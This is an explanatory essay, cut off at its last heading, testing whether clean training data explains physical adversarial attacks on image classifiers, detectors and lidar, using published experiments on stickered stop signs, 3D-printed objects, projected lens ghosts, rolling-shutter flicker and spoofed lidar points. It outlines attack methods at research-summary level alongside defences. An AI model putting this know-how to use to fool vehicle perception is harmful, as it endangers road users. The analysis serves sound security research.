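# Does training on clean images explain why physical adversarial attacks work?

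## What is the claim, and what does it predict?

A perception model is a program that turns a sensor's readings into a statement about the world, such as "this picture contains a cat" or "there is a pedestrian ahead". Nearly all current perception models are neural networks, which learn from a training set, a large collection of example inputs usually labelled with the right answers. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to an input can make such a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen, by hand or with an optimiser, so that the model errs where a person would not.

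Many adversarial attacks happen entirely inside a computer. Physical attacks work on real objects in front of real sensors, using stickers, printed patterns, projected light or false signals. One explanation for why physical attacks work, the clean-training account, is that the models learned from clean, well-exposed pictures and then had to cope with the noise of physical sensing. This sounds plausible, but people can mean quite different things by it.

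### One stop sign

The running example here is a well-known experiment from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The team trained a small neural network on the 17 most common signs in LISA, an American road-sign dataset, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly. They then computed a pattern of black and white stickers, put it on a real stop sign and photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The network labelled it "Speed Limit 45" all 15 times. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, the network gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Some margins were narrow (at 5 feet and 45 degrees the scores were 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop"), and the team cropped the images by hand before classifying them.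 But the network labelled a stop sign without stickers correctly in every frame, so the stickers clearly caused the errors.

A sensing chain turns light from the sign into the network's input. The light passes through a lens, a sensor chip converts it into electrical signals, the camera's electronics turn those into pixel values, and software crops and resizes the result. (For lidar, which measures distance with lasers, the chain starts with a laser pulse.) Every step can add blur or noise, shift a colour or lose detail. An idealised input is a training example that is sharp, well lit, and free of most noise, weather and interference.

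A digital attack skips the chain. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an attack in which the attacker has full access to the numbers that enter the model. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the photograph of the stop sign and *y* for the label "stop". The attacker looks for a change δ, with a size under a limit ε by some stated measure of distance, such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. This change is called a norm-bounded perturbation. A common limit for small colour pictures is 8/255, so no colour value may move by more than about 3% of its range. On the stop sign, that would be a faint speckle over the whole photograph, including the background, that most people would never notice.

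In a physically realizable attack, the attacker changes the object, the scene or the signal on its way to the sensor, without editing the digital input. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) gives printed eyeglass frames and adversarial patches as examples. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers one region and is optimised to change the model's output. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write the resulting input as *x* + *R*(*M*(δ), *c*), where *M* is manufacturing (printing the stickers), *R* is the sensor's re-sampling of the scene, and *c* is the conditions, such as light, distance and weather. Physical attacks tend to be visible because the attacker chooses the perturbation δ but only partly controls what *M* and *R* do to it. As *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022)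 points out, the perturbation has to be strong enough for a sensor to capture.

### Three versions of the account

The strong version of the claim is that physical attacks work because the training images lacked the disturbances of physical sensing. On this view, a network reads a stop sign with stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" because its training set had too few stop signs that were dirty, blurred, half-covered or obscured by glare. Adding enough of them would make the stickers stop working. Nobody appears to have defended this in print as a finished theory, so we have to derive its predictions ourselves.

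The moderate version holds only that the absence of such disturbances makes attacks easier. Three papers present this view or closely related ones. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, hypothesise that human vision owes part of its robustness to the constant blurred, colour-poor signal from the edge of the visual field. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, point to childhood instead, noting that infants begin with poor acuity and weak contrast, whereas engineers train networks on high-fidelity images throughout. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) draws the same contrast and proposes a training schedule that runs from heavy blur to full sharpness. All three share the clean-training account's idea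 that training only on perfect images leaves a network fragile, though none is about rain on a lens or electronic noise.

The broad version of the claim is that any successful attack input is one that the training data failed to cover. Similar statements are common. Wang and colleagues remark in passing that making adversarial examples "requires finding out-of-distribution (OOD) data", meaning inputs unlike those in the training set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) covers adversarial attacks in its chapter on generalising beyond the training distribution. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) lists, among existing hypotheses, that training sets cannot cover the whole input domain and so leave blind spots.

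The broad version of the claim can be counted as true whatever happens. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows roughly 10^7,398 different pictures. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. The stickered stop sign was missing from the training data, but so was nearly every ordinary stop sign that the network classified correctly. Being absent from the training data therefore explains neither the failures nor the successes. Defining a region as covered when the model behaves well there would make the claim true by definition.

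The claim is testable only if its proponents define coverage without looking at the model's errors. For example, they could claim that natural images occupy a thin surface (a "manifold") within the space of all possible pictures, and that models fail only off that surface, where they had no training examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele found adversarial examples on the manifold too.

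### Average error and worst-case error

Much of the dispute depends on whether "robust" refers to random corruptions or worst-case perturbations. A random corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, arises without regard to the model. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change within a stated limit, and someone has to search for it. A model can do very well against random corruptions and still fail completely against worst-case perturbations.

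Suppose the stop sign has twelve patches, and each is either bare or covered by a black or white sticker. That makes 3^12 = 531,441 patterns. Suppose also that the network reads the sign correctly with 99.9% of them. Someone who tests it with 100 random patterns has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and may well report that stickers are not a problem. But an attacker needs only one of the roughly 531 patterns that fool the network.

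An attacker who can read the network's confidence scores can sometimes find it in few trials. The attacker starts with the bare sign, tries every possible single sticker, keeps the one that lowers the score for "stop" the most, and repeats. Filling all twelve patches this way takes at most 156 trials. If the network improved until only one of the 531,441 patterns fooled it, its accuracy on random patterns would rise to 99.9998% and blind guessing would be hopeless, but the guided search would still take at most 156 trials. The search might fail in this invented example, but against ordinary image networks, searches that follow the network's own gradients (the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the error) almost always succeed.

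Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It measures the worst case, so if every test sign has at least one pattern that makes the model misclassify it, and the attacker finds that pattern, robust accuracy is zero, however rare such patterns are. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary small images and 0% robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit. They also point out that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since no one can try every perturbation and a better attack may turn up later.

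This is awkward for the clean-training account. Adding noise, blur and rain to the training set teaches a model about typical disturbances, so its average error should fall, but its worst-case error may not. The worst case might improve if the regions where rare failures occur shrink or move further from the original images as common failures disappear. Some theoretical work does tie errors in random noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example, but the clean-training account depends on that link and cannot assume it.

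### Four predictions

The strong version commits its holder to four things that experiments can check. The moderate version implies weaker forms of the first three.

1. Models that fail under attack should also fail under comparable random corruption. If unfamiliar disturbances are what defeat the network, it should matter little whether anyone aimed them. "Comparable" has to mean the same kind and size of change: for the stop sign, stickers of the same area and colours in random places. An early observation runs the other way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), citing the work that first described these attacks, reports that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. A defender can reply that noise does cause some errors, and that the attacker merely finds the nearest of them.

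2. Training on realistic disturbances should remove most attacks. Here the strong and moderate versions part company, since the moderate one promises only an improvement. The disturbances must come from the world and not from an attack on the model. Adversarial training, in which engineers generate worst-case perturbations against the model as it learns and train on those, would be no test, because it puts the attacks themselves into the training set and almost any theory would expect that to help. Shah and Raj come closer to a fair test. Their networks, which work on images with simulated peripheral blur, noise and faded colour, scored 12 to 25 percentage points higher on perturbed images than the ordinary network did, but adversarial training still gave better protection against attacks. Their method also blurs the image at test time, so the training data cannot take all the credit. As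 far as it goes, this favours the moderate version.

3. Models that learned from real sensor recordings should be much safer. Footage from a working camera contains the faults of the sensing chain without anyone having to simulate them. The clean comparison would take two copies of one network, train one on polished pictures and the other on recordings from the sensor it will use, and attack both. The stop-sign experiment is suggestive at most. LISA consists of pictures of signs on real roads, and so does the German dataset behind a second network that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, which read the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary tests. Real-road pictures did not prevent the attack. Neither network had a twin with cleaner training, though, so the experiment cannot show whether such pictures helped a little.

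4. Attacks should need the physical world's noise in order to work. If the fault lies in a mismatch between clean training and noisy sensing, then removing the sensing should remove the fault. This prediction is in trouble already. Salvatore and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with 76.52% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% under a purely digital attack, in which no camera re-photographs anything. Physical noise often gets in the attacker's way, too. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that digital adversarial examples lose effectiveness once someone prints them or points a camera at them, and Eykholt and colleagues describe environmental noise as something that can destroy a perturbation. Their attack worked because they designed the stickers to survive it, and they warn that defences should not count on such noise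 for protection.

A defender of the strong version has one reasonable reply to the fourth prediction. Sensor noise may matter only during training, because a network that never saw noisy images never learned to ignore small irregularities, and a digital attacker exploits that same gap. This reply drops the claim that noisy sensing triggers the failure but still holds that clean training causes it, so it depends on whether the first two predictions are correct.

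### The rival accounts

The clean-training account has no single established theory to compete with, because researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* found no universally accepted hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues called the cause an open question in 2024, and Salvatore and colleagues write in 2026 that there is still no consensus.

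The oldest of the main rival explanations, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes pushing the same way add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin think the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer changes, tilts until it passes very close to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Others argue from geometry that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every correctly classified input has a misclassified one close by. Salvatore and colleagues focus on the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They find that this set fills nearly every dimension of image space and so comes close to any image.

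Some explanations concern the network's internals. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work that connects the weakness to weight matrices that greatly magnify certain small changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that networks pack more features into their neurons than will fit without interference. Schmidt and colleagues offer the closest rival to the clean-training account, since they also attribute the weakness to the training set, though to its size rather than its cleanliness. They proved for a simple statistical model that learning to resist attacks takes far more examples than learning to be accurate.

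## How does an attack on a physical object survive the camera?

A digital attack on the stop sign produces a file of pixel values. To get the same effect from a real sign, an attacker has to reproduce those values in ink or paint. A camera then turns the ink or paint back into pixel values for the network, but these never quite match the ones in the file.

### What happens to a pattern on the way

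Printing is the first step that distorts the pattern, because a printer can make only some colours and imitates the rest with tiny dots. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found significant colour errors that varied from print to print, even with state-of-the-art 3D printers. Their simulation of these errors let each colour channel shift by up to 15% of its range, about five times the change an attack can make to any pixel under the 8/255 limit. An even tint over the whole object would preserve the contrasts within the pattern, but printers and cameras also handle fine-grained noise badly, as Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*.

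Distance does more damage, because each camera pixel then averages the colours of a larger area of the sign. Bagley and colleagues describe this mixing as a main reason why patches weaken with distance. If an attack brightens every second pixel by 8 and darkens its neighbours by 8, in a chequerboard, then from twice as far away each pixel covers the area of two brightened pixels and two darkened ones, and the changes average to zero. If the attack instead brightens one whole corner of the sign by 8, the corner is still brighter by 8 from the greater distance. At 40 feet the sign's image is one-eighth as wide as at 5 feet, so each pixel covers an area that 64 pixels covered before.

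Seen from 60 degrees to one side, the sign looks half as wide, so detail merges horizontally but not vertically. Changes in lighting brighten or darken the whole pattern. The sensor also adds noise. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that most pixels changed between photographs of the same object taken every 30 seconds in a controlled setting. Finally, software crops the picture and resizes it for the network, and the resizing mixes pixels again.

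### The print-and-photograph experiment

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested how much of an ordinary digital attack survives printing and photography. They computed small perturbations against Inception v3, an image classifier, without accounting for the printer or the camera. They then printed the altered and unaltered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, pointed roughly straight at the page under normal indoor light. Software used square codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the photos.

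"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compares three ways of computing the perturbation. The fast method calculates once which direction to move each pixel to raise the network's error, then moves every pixel the full permitted distance. The iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates after each one. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label the network considers least likely, so that a dog is classified as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

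The main measure was the destruction rate, which is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. An attack counted as successful if the network classified the image correctly before it and wrongly after it. The results below are for randomly chosen images and a limit of 16 on a scale of 255.

| Method | Ordinary images: accuracy on file → photo | Adversarial images: accuracy on file → photo | Destruction rate |
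|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% → 79.8% | 36.3% → 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterative | 81.4% → 72.9% | 28.4% → 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 79.4% → 71.1% | 1.0% → 60.0% | 72.2% |

Each row is based on about a hundred images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend down the last column is too large to be chance. The least-likely-class method was by far the most effective attack when the network was given the digital images directly, reducing its accuracy to 1%, but by far the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. The crude fast method was almost as effective on the photographed prints as on the digital images.

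Kurakin and colleagues explain this by how finely each method tunes its perturbation. An iterative attack adjusts the pixels until its effect depends on their exact values in combination (they call these "subtle co-adaptations"), which a little blur or noise disrupts. The fast method makes a large change to every pixel in a roughly correct direction, which still works after some of the change is lost.

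Another of their results fits this explanation. They repeated the test using only attacked images that had been given a wrong label with at least 80% confidence. With the fast method, these images survived better, as one would expect, and the destruction rate fell to 5.1%. But the rate rose to 60.0% with the iterative method and to 87.5% with the least-likely-class method. So when a finely tuned attack produced high confidence on the computer, it was, if anything, less likely to survive the camera.

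Cutting the limit on perturbation size from 16 to 2 raised the fast method's destruction rate from 12.5% to 61.1%. In digital tests of one disturbance at a time, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and iterative attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the iterative ones.

### The objection from moving cameras

A phone held straight over a sheet of paper is an easy case for the attacker. A moving car is a harder one, because a sign's size and angle keep changing as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes are enough to defeat such attacks. They worked mainly with YOLO, a detector, or network that finds and labels the objects in a whole scene, whereas a classifier gives one label to one picture.

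They printed stop signs with perturbations computed by three standard methods and photographed them from half a metre and a metre and a half. (The prints were on A4 paper, so these distances correspond to several metres from a full-sized sign.) With the iterative attack, the destruction rate was 32% at the shorter distance and 86% at the longer one. At a metre and a half, the detector found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise detected the altered signs about as well as the clean ones. They argued that even if an attack worked at one distance, a car could take a majority vote over many frames.

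The experiment had weak points. The detector missed most clean signs at the longer distance, and the team conceded that their attack wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. In one contrary result, signs made with the fast method against a separate classifier carried a coarser pattern and worked better from further away. Detection, relative to clean signs, fell from 70% at half a metre to 23% at a metre and a half. So distance defeated only the patterns whose effect depended on fine detail.

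Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. They thought that if no one could, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

### Averaging over views

The answer came within months. The attacks that Lu and colleagues had tested were all computed for a single fixed picture, and there was no reason to expect them to work on any other. Athalye and colleagues proposed computing the pattern for a whole range of pictures at once, a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. It looks for the altered object *x′* that makes the following as large as possible:

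E*ₜ*∼*T* [ log *P*(*k* | *t*(*x′*)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is the original image or surface, and *k* is the wrong label the attacker wants. A transformation *t* represents one way of viewing the object, such as turned by 20 degrees in dim light with some camera noise. *T* is the distribution from which the attacker draws *t*, and E is the average over *T*. *P*(*k* | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label for the altered object *x′* under transformation *t*. The function *d* measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same transformation, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern.

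An attack on a single picture is the special case in which *T* contains one view. With many views, a pattern that works in only a few of them scores badly. If there are ten equally likely views and we ignore the second term, a finely tuned pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other nine scores about −4.1. A coarser pattern that reaches only 0.6, but in every view, scores about −0.5. Because of the logarithm, a single weak view can also lower the score a lot. A pattern with 0.99 in nine views and 0.001 in the tenth scores about −0.7, still below the coarser pattern, despite a much higher average probability.

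The same selection happens at each step of the search. The optimiser calculates how each point on the surface should change for each view in a sample, then averages the results. Changes that conflict between views cancel out, as happens with the chequerboard, because a shift of one pixel swaps its light and dark squares. Changes that help from most views add up, and these tend to be broad and coarse.

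Athalye and colleagues report that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of transformations. For example, surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together takes a larger perturbation than surviving rotation alone. The attack is not guaranteed to work for views outside *T*. No pattern can survive every transformation, since replacing each pixel with a random value would erase it.

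### A turtle, a baseball and some stop signs

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on a thousand flat images, with random rotation, scaling, shifts, brightness and noise. On average, the altered images received the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the random views. They then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour, with randomly drawn target labels of "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball, and photographed each object 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16%, and was right in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

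The simulated views only crudely approximated a real camera, which makes the result more impressive. But the views varied only slightly in distance, and Lu and colleagues had worried most about distance.

Eykholt and colleagues developed a similar method for road signs around the same time. They averaged over both simulated changes and photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, because they suspected that simulation alone would miss subtle physical effects. Their method also restricted changes to the surface of the sign and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

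A full-sized poster of a subtly altered stop sign, pasted over the real one, also fooled the LISA network, which classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary picture and every sampled frame of the drive. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded in 67% of the stationary pictures. Against the second network, trained on German signs, black and white stickers succeeded in 87.5% of the drive-by frames. A single sticker also made Inception v3 label a microwave oven as a phone in nine pictures out of ten. These networks were small or early by today's standards, but the experiments showed that one printed pattern could work from many positions.

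### The argument over cropping

Lu, Sibai and colleagues were initially unconvinced by the attack. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports their tests of two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the stickered signs. Both detectors found these signs about as well as real ones. The team suspected that the cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was. Cropping each picture to the edges of the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels makes near and far signs look much the same to the classifier. A detector has to find the sign, draws its box inaccurately, and may also use the surroundings.

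Eykholt and colleagues later tested how much the attack depended on careful cropping by using partly random crops that kept most of the sign in view. The LISA network then mislabeled the sign 90% of the time, and 70% of the time it gave the label the attacker wanted. So careful cropping had helped the attack but did not account for most of the effect.

By December 2017 the critics had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and printed three of them. All three had worked well digitally, but two of the printed signs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third had a far more extreme pattern and fooled the detector more often. The detector found it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was smaller, so the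 comparison probably understates the attack's effect.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) got stronger results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* by adding changes of position, size and perspective to the average. YOLO v2 failed to detect a stop sign covered by their poster in 85.6% of the video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. With stickers on a real sign, the figures were 85% and 63.5%. These results contradict the claim that detectors are safe because they search the whole scene, although both attacks worked less often outdoors.

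### What later work changed

Averaging over transformations is now a routine part of computing a patch, according to Bagley and colleagues. More recent work has focused on making the simulated camera more realistic. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on attacks with patterned 3D surfaces, claims that better simulation of how light forms an image has largely closed the gap between digital and physical results. It also claims that the main obstacle now is getting a pattern made for one model to work on another.

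Physical attacks still seem to lose effectiveness in many cases when they are printed and photographed. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches against robot-control models, reports that a patch computed only digitally generally stops working once printed, and the study had to correct for colour changes first. In the experiments for *SwitchPatch* (2025), the attack succeeded less often as the camera moved away. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that a patch's effect can depend strongly on which camera takes the picture, because cameras process the raw signal differently. *AdvScene* (2026) still lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise as a central challenge. Attackers face the same losses as in 2016, though they now have much better ways of coping with them.

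The early tests also examined only the output of one network. Production vehicles combine many frames and often several sensors. Some attacks interfere with a sensor directly instead of using a printed object.

### Sensing noise is the attacker's problem

This evidence counts against the strong version of the clean-training account, which predicts that attacks need sensing noise. In Kurakin's table, printing and photographing lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 9 points, so unfamiliar sensing did cause some errors. But it raised accuracy on the least-likely-class adversarial images by 59 points. If sensing noise made the attack work, accuracy on those images should have fallen.

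In simulations by Athalye and colleagues, the network was still right 70.0% of the time when the original images underwent random rotation, scaling, noise and similar disturbances. With the attack added, it was right 0.9% of the time under the same kinds of disturbance. The disturbances alone therefore account for only a small part of the failure.

Some defence researchers assume that physical noise helps the defender. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) treats robust accuracy under simulated attacks as a lower bound on robust accuracy under real ones, on the grounds that fabrication errors and sampling noise would weaken a real attack.

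Digital results do not always predict which models will fail against physical attacks, though. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), researchers attacked classifiers that read ballot marks, then printed and scanned the altered marks. Some attacks still worked at a strength the researchers judged invisible on paper. But two of the networks that were highly vulnerable on the computer were not especially vulnerable after printing. Noise still spoiled attacks here, but more for some models than for others.

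These experiments attacked networks that had already been trained and did not vary the training, so they cannot rule out that training on noisy images would have stopped the digital attack too. They do remove the simplest reason for believing that clean training explains physical attacks, which was that these attacks happen where sensing is messy.

If one pattern fools a network from many angles and distances, the network must make consistent mistakes across those views. Lu and colleagues considered whether training on varied views could cause this, since a network that has learned to carry its correct answers from one view to another may carry its errors across too. They thought this explanation would need compelling evidence and preferred to attribute the effect to cropping. But cropping cannot undo the rotation of a solid object, so the turtle makes the first explanation more plausible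 than it looked. It remains unproven, but if it is right, some of the variety that the clean-training account recommends would also help physical attacks keep working across views.

### Unfamiliar patterns

The clean-image explanation fits the attack patterns better. A perturbation designed to survive a camera ends up large, coarse and visible, and few training sets contain turtles with such markings or stop signs with rectangles stuck on them. In this respect, physical attacks resemble unfamiliar inputs more than digital attacks do.

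Lu and colleagues suggested that tiny perturbations and obvious patterns may work differently. They hypothesised that a tiny perturbation works by adding up many small numerical effects, which any change of view disturbs, while an obvious pattern works because the network recognises something in it. In their tests, halving the resolution of a picture and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten single-picture attacks, but not for the printed sign with the extreme pattern (72 detections in 209 frames, against 78 without the treatment). This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, since a coarse pattern would survive smoothing whatever the mechanism.

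If unfamiliar appearance is the cause, however, the problem would be what the training images show, rather than how clean they are. Adding a sharp, well-lit photograph of a stickered stop sign would help as much as adding a blurred one. It is also unclear how much unfamiliarity alone can mislead a classifier. The stop-sign experiment used a bare sign as its baseline, rather than one with randomly placed stickers, although Eykholt and colleagues noticed that an attack's success depended on where the changes were placed on the object.

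Unfamiliarity alone also does not easily explain which mistakes the network makes, since a strange object might be expected to produce scattered wrong answers. The network classified the turtle as a rifle, the target label picked at random from about a thousand, in 82 of 100 photographs. When "rifle" was not the top answer, a related label such as "revolver" or "holster" often was. The turtle's pattern evidently contained something the network associates with guns, and the network must have learned that association from its training pictures.

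Results on a second model were mixed. A pattern that works only because it is unfamiliar should fool other networks trained on similar pictures about as often as the one it was made for. Indoors, the 2018 poster by Eykholt and colleagues, which was computed against YOLO v2, fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames, nearly the same rate as YOLO v2. Outdoors, it fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of frames and YOLO v2 in 72.5%, so a good part of the effect there depended on the particular network.

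## What do attacks on cameras, lidar and production vehicles show?

A printed pattern changes the scene. An attacker can also target the sensor directly by shining light into a camera's lens, disrupting how the camera reads out its pixels, or sending false laser pulses to a lidar. The clean-training account should explain these sensor attacks well, because they cause glare, stripes and stray lidar returns, sensing faults that few training sets are likely to contain.

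Attacks on the scene have become harder to spot. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted printed patches to the rim of a traffic sign, leaving its number or arrow visible. They assumed the attacker knows the network, but also tested the patterns on networks not used to design them. In tests of four kinds of sign-recognition network on a large dataset of real traffic signs, the altered signs were misread up to 90% of the time. Printed versions also worked from various distances and angles.

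### Light in the lens

Bright light bounces around inside a lens and leaves pale shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) showed in *GhostImage* that a projector can put a pattern inside such a ghost. The ghost and the projector appear in different places, so the pattern can overlap a stop sign in the picture without the projector blocking the sign. The camera's automatic exposure also helps the attacker by darkening the rest of the scene when bright light arrives.

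Their attacker works from a distance and cannot touch the camera or see its pictures, but can buy a similar camera to study. The weaker version of this attacker knows only the camera, and the stronger version also knows the classifier. Either can try to create a sign where there is none or change one sign into another. The team tested both versions on a camera designed for automated driving and a classifier trained on eight kinds of sign from LISA, the road-sign dataset used in the stop-sign experiment. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the exact label the attacker wanted.

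The weaker attacker projected a picture of the sign they wanted the system to see over a real sign. When the team combined the two pictures on a computer, at the quality possible from one metre, the attack worked 95% of the time, compared with 33% through the real lens. At five metres, where the projected picture is much coarser, it worked 13% of the time on the computer and 0% through the lens. As with printed patterns, the sensing chain greatly reduced the attack's success rate.

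The stronger attacker optimised the pattern against the classifier and allowed for the distortions of the projector and camera. With the camera on the bonnet of a car and the projector at the kerb about four metres away, the attack made the classifier mistake signs for the ones the attacker had chosen in 51% of attempts at dusk and 42.9% at night. It never worked at noon, because sunlight overpowered the projection. The weaker attacker's plain pictures succeeded in only 10% of attempts from four metres, even indoors. Both attackers put the same kind of stray light into the same camera, so the difference comes from the optimised pattern rather than from unfamiliar glare.

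Some of the weaker attacker's successes need little explanation. If a projector adds a recognisable stop sign to the camera's image and the classifier labels it a stop sign, a person looking at the same image might well agree. There is no real sign there, but the classifier has arguably made no mistake, and better training would not help.

Man and colleagues also point out that the ghost has to cover the sign almost completely. Against a moving car, an attacker who didn't track the camera accurately would hit the sign only now and then. The attack was less effective on a second camera with a simpler lens, creating false signs 75% of the time from one metre and 12.5% from four.

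### Stripes from the sensor's readout

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains that a light whose brightness changes during the exposure leaves horizontal stripes, because some rows are exposed when the light is brightest and others when it is dimmest. Cameras with a global shutter expose all rows at once.

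An attacker can cause such stripes on purpose by pointing a bright, rapidly changing light at the camera. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected ones to semi-professional surveillance models. With suitable settings, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects that modern detectors would otherwise have found. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack.

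This attack fits the strong version of the clean-training account better than any other in this section. The sensor produces a fault that ordinary training pictures rarely show, and the detector stops finding objects. But 75% is the best result from a thorough search over settings, so it is a worst case, and typical flicker from a street lamp might do far less. Köhler and colleagues proposed defending the detector with an addition that recognises the attack, which leaves open whether a detector trained on striped pictures would have kept finding the objects.

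### False lidar returns

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their return. Each return becomes a point in space, and together the points form a "point cloud" that a neural network uses to detect cars and people. If an attacker sends well-timed pulses at the lidar, it records points where there is nothing.

Stray points alone do not usually make a car. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several attempts to replay false points, in various shapes, against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. None of them produced an obstacle. Choosing the points by optimisation did, in about 75% of cases, according to Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They found that such optimised patterns were narrowly tuned, though. Of 20 that fooled a later version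 of Apollo, none fooled either of two other detectors. (That later version was also the one model they tested that blind replay could fool.)

In the earlier attack, about 60 false points were enough to fake a car just ahead, although a real car in that position returns about 2,000. The researchers traced this to occlusion, which is when one object hides part of another. A car behind another car may return only a few dozen points, and a detector has to learn to recognise it. But the detectors had not learned that such a sparse cluster makes sense as a car only when something stands in front of it, so they also accepted one as a car on an empty stretch of road.

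Sun and colleagues built an attack on this weakness. Their attacker sits by the roadside or in a nearby vehicle, knows nothing about the detector, and can add at most 200 false points, a limit the team measured on a real lidar. The attacker tries to make the detector report a car directly ahead, which could make the vehicle brake hard. The team tested three detectors of different designs on around 15,000 samples from KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. They added the false points in software. With 60 points, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors.

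*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) repeated the experiment with patterns of partly hidden vehicles cut from KITTI, and again found high success rates close to the front of the car. So a fragment of an ordinary recording can work as an attack when moved to a place where it could not physically occur.

The defences rely on the same physics. Sun and colleagues added a check for empty space inside the supposed car and for points in impossible positions along the line of sight. This cut the attack's mean success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. A redesigned network that makes more use of the sensor's view, which shows which objects block others, cut it to 2.3%. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) proposes looking for the shadow behind an object, the region that the laser cannot reach if the object is real.

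Occlusion explains why detectors report cars that don't exist better than it explains why they miss real ones. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers now consider hiding a real object more dangerous than inventing a false one, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision, and that better equipment has made hiding attacks more powerful. If an attack removes most of an object's lidar returns, too little may remain for any detector to recognise, however it was trained.

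### From single frames to a moving car

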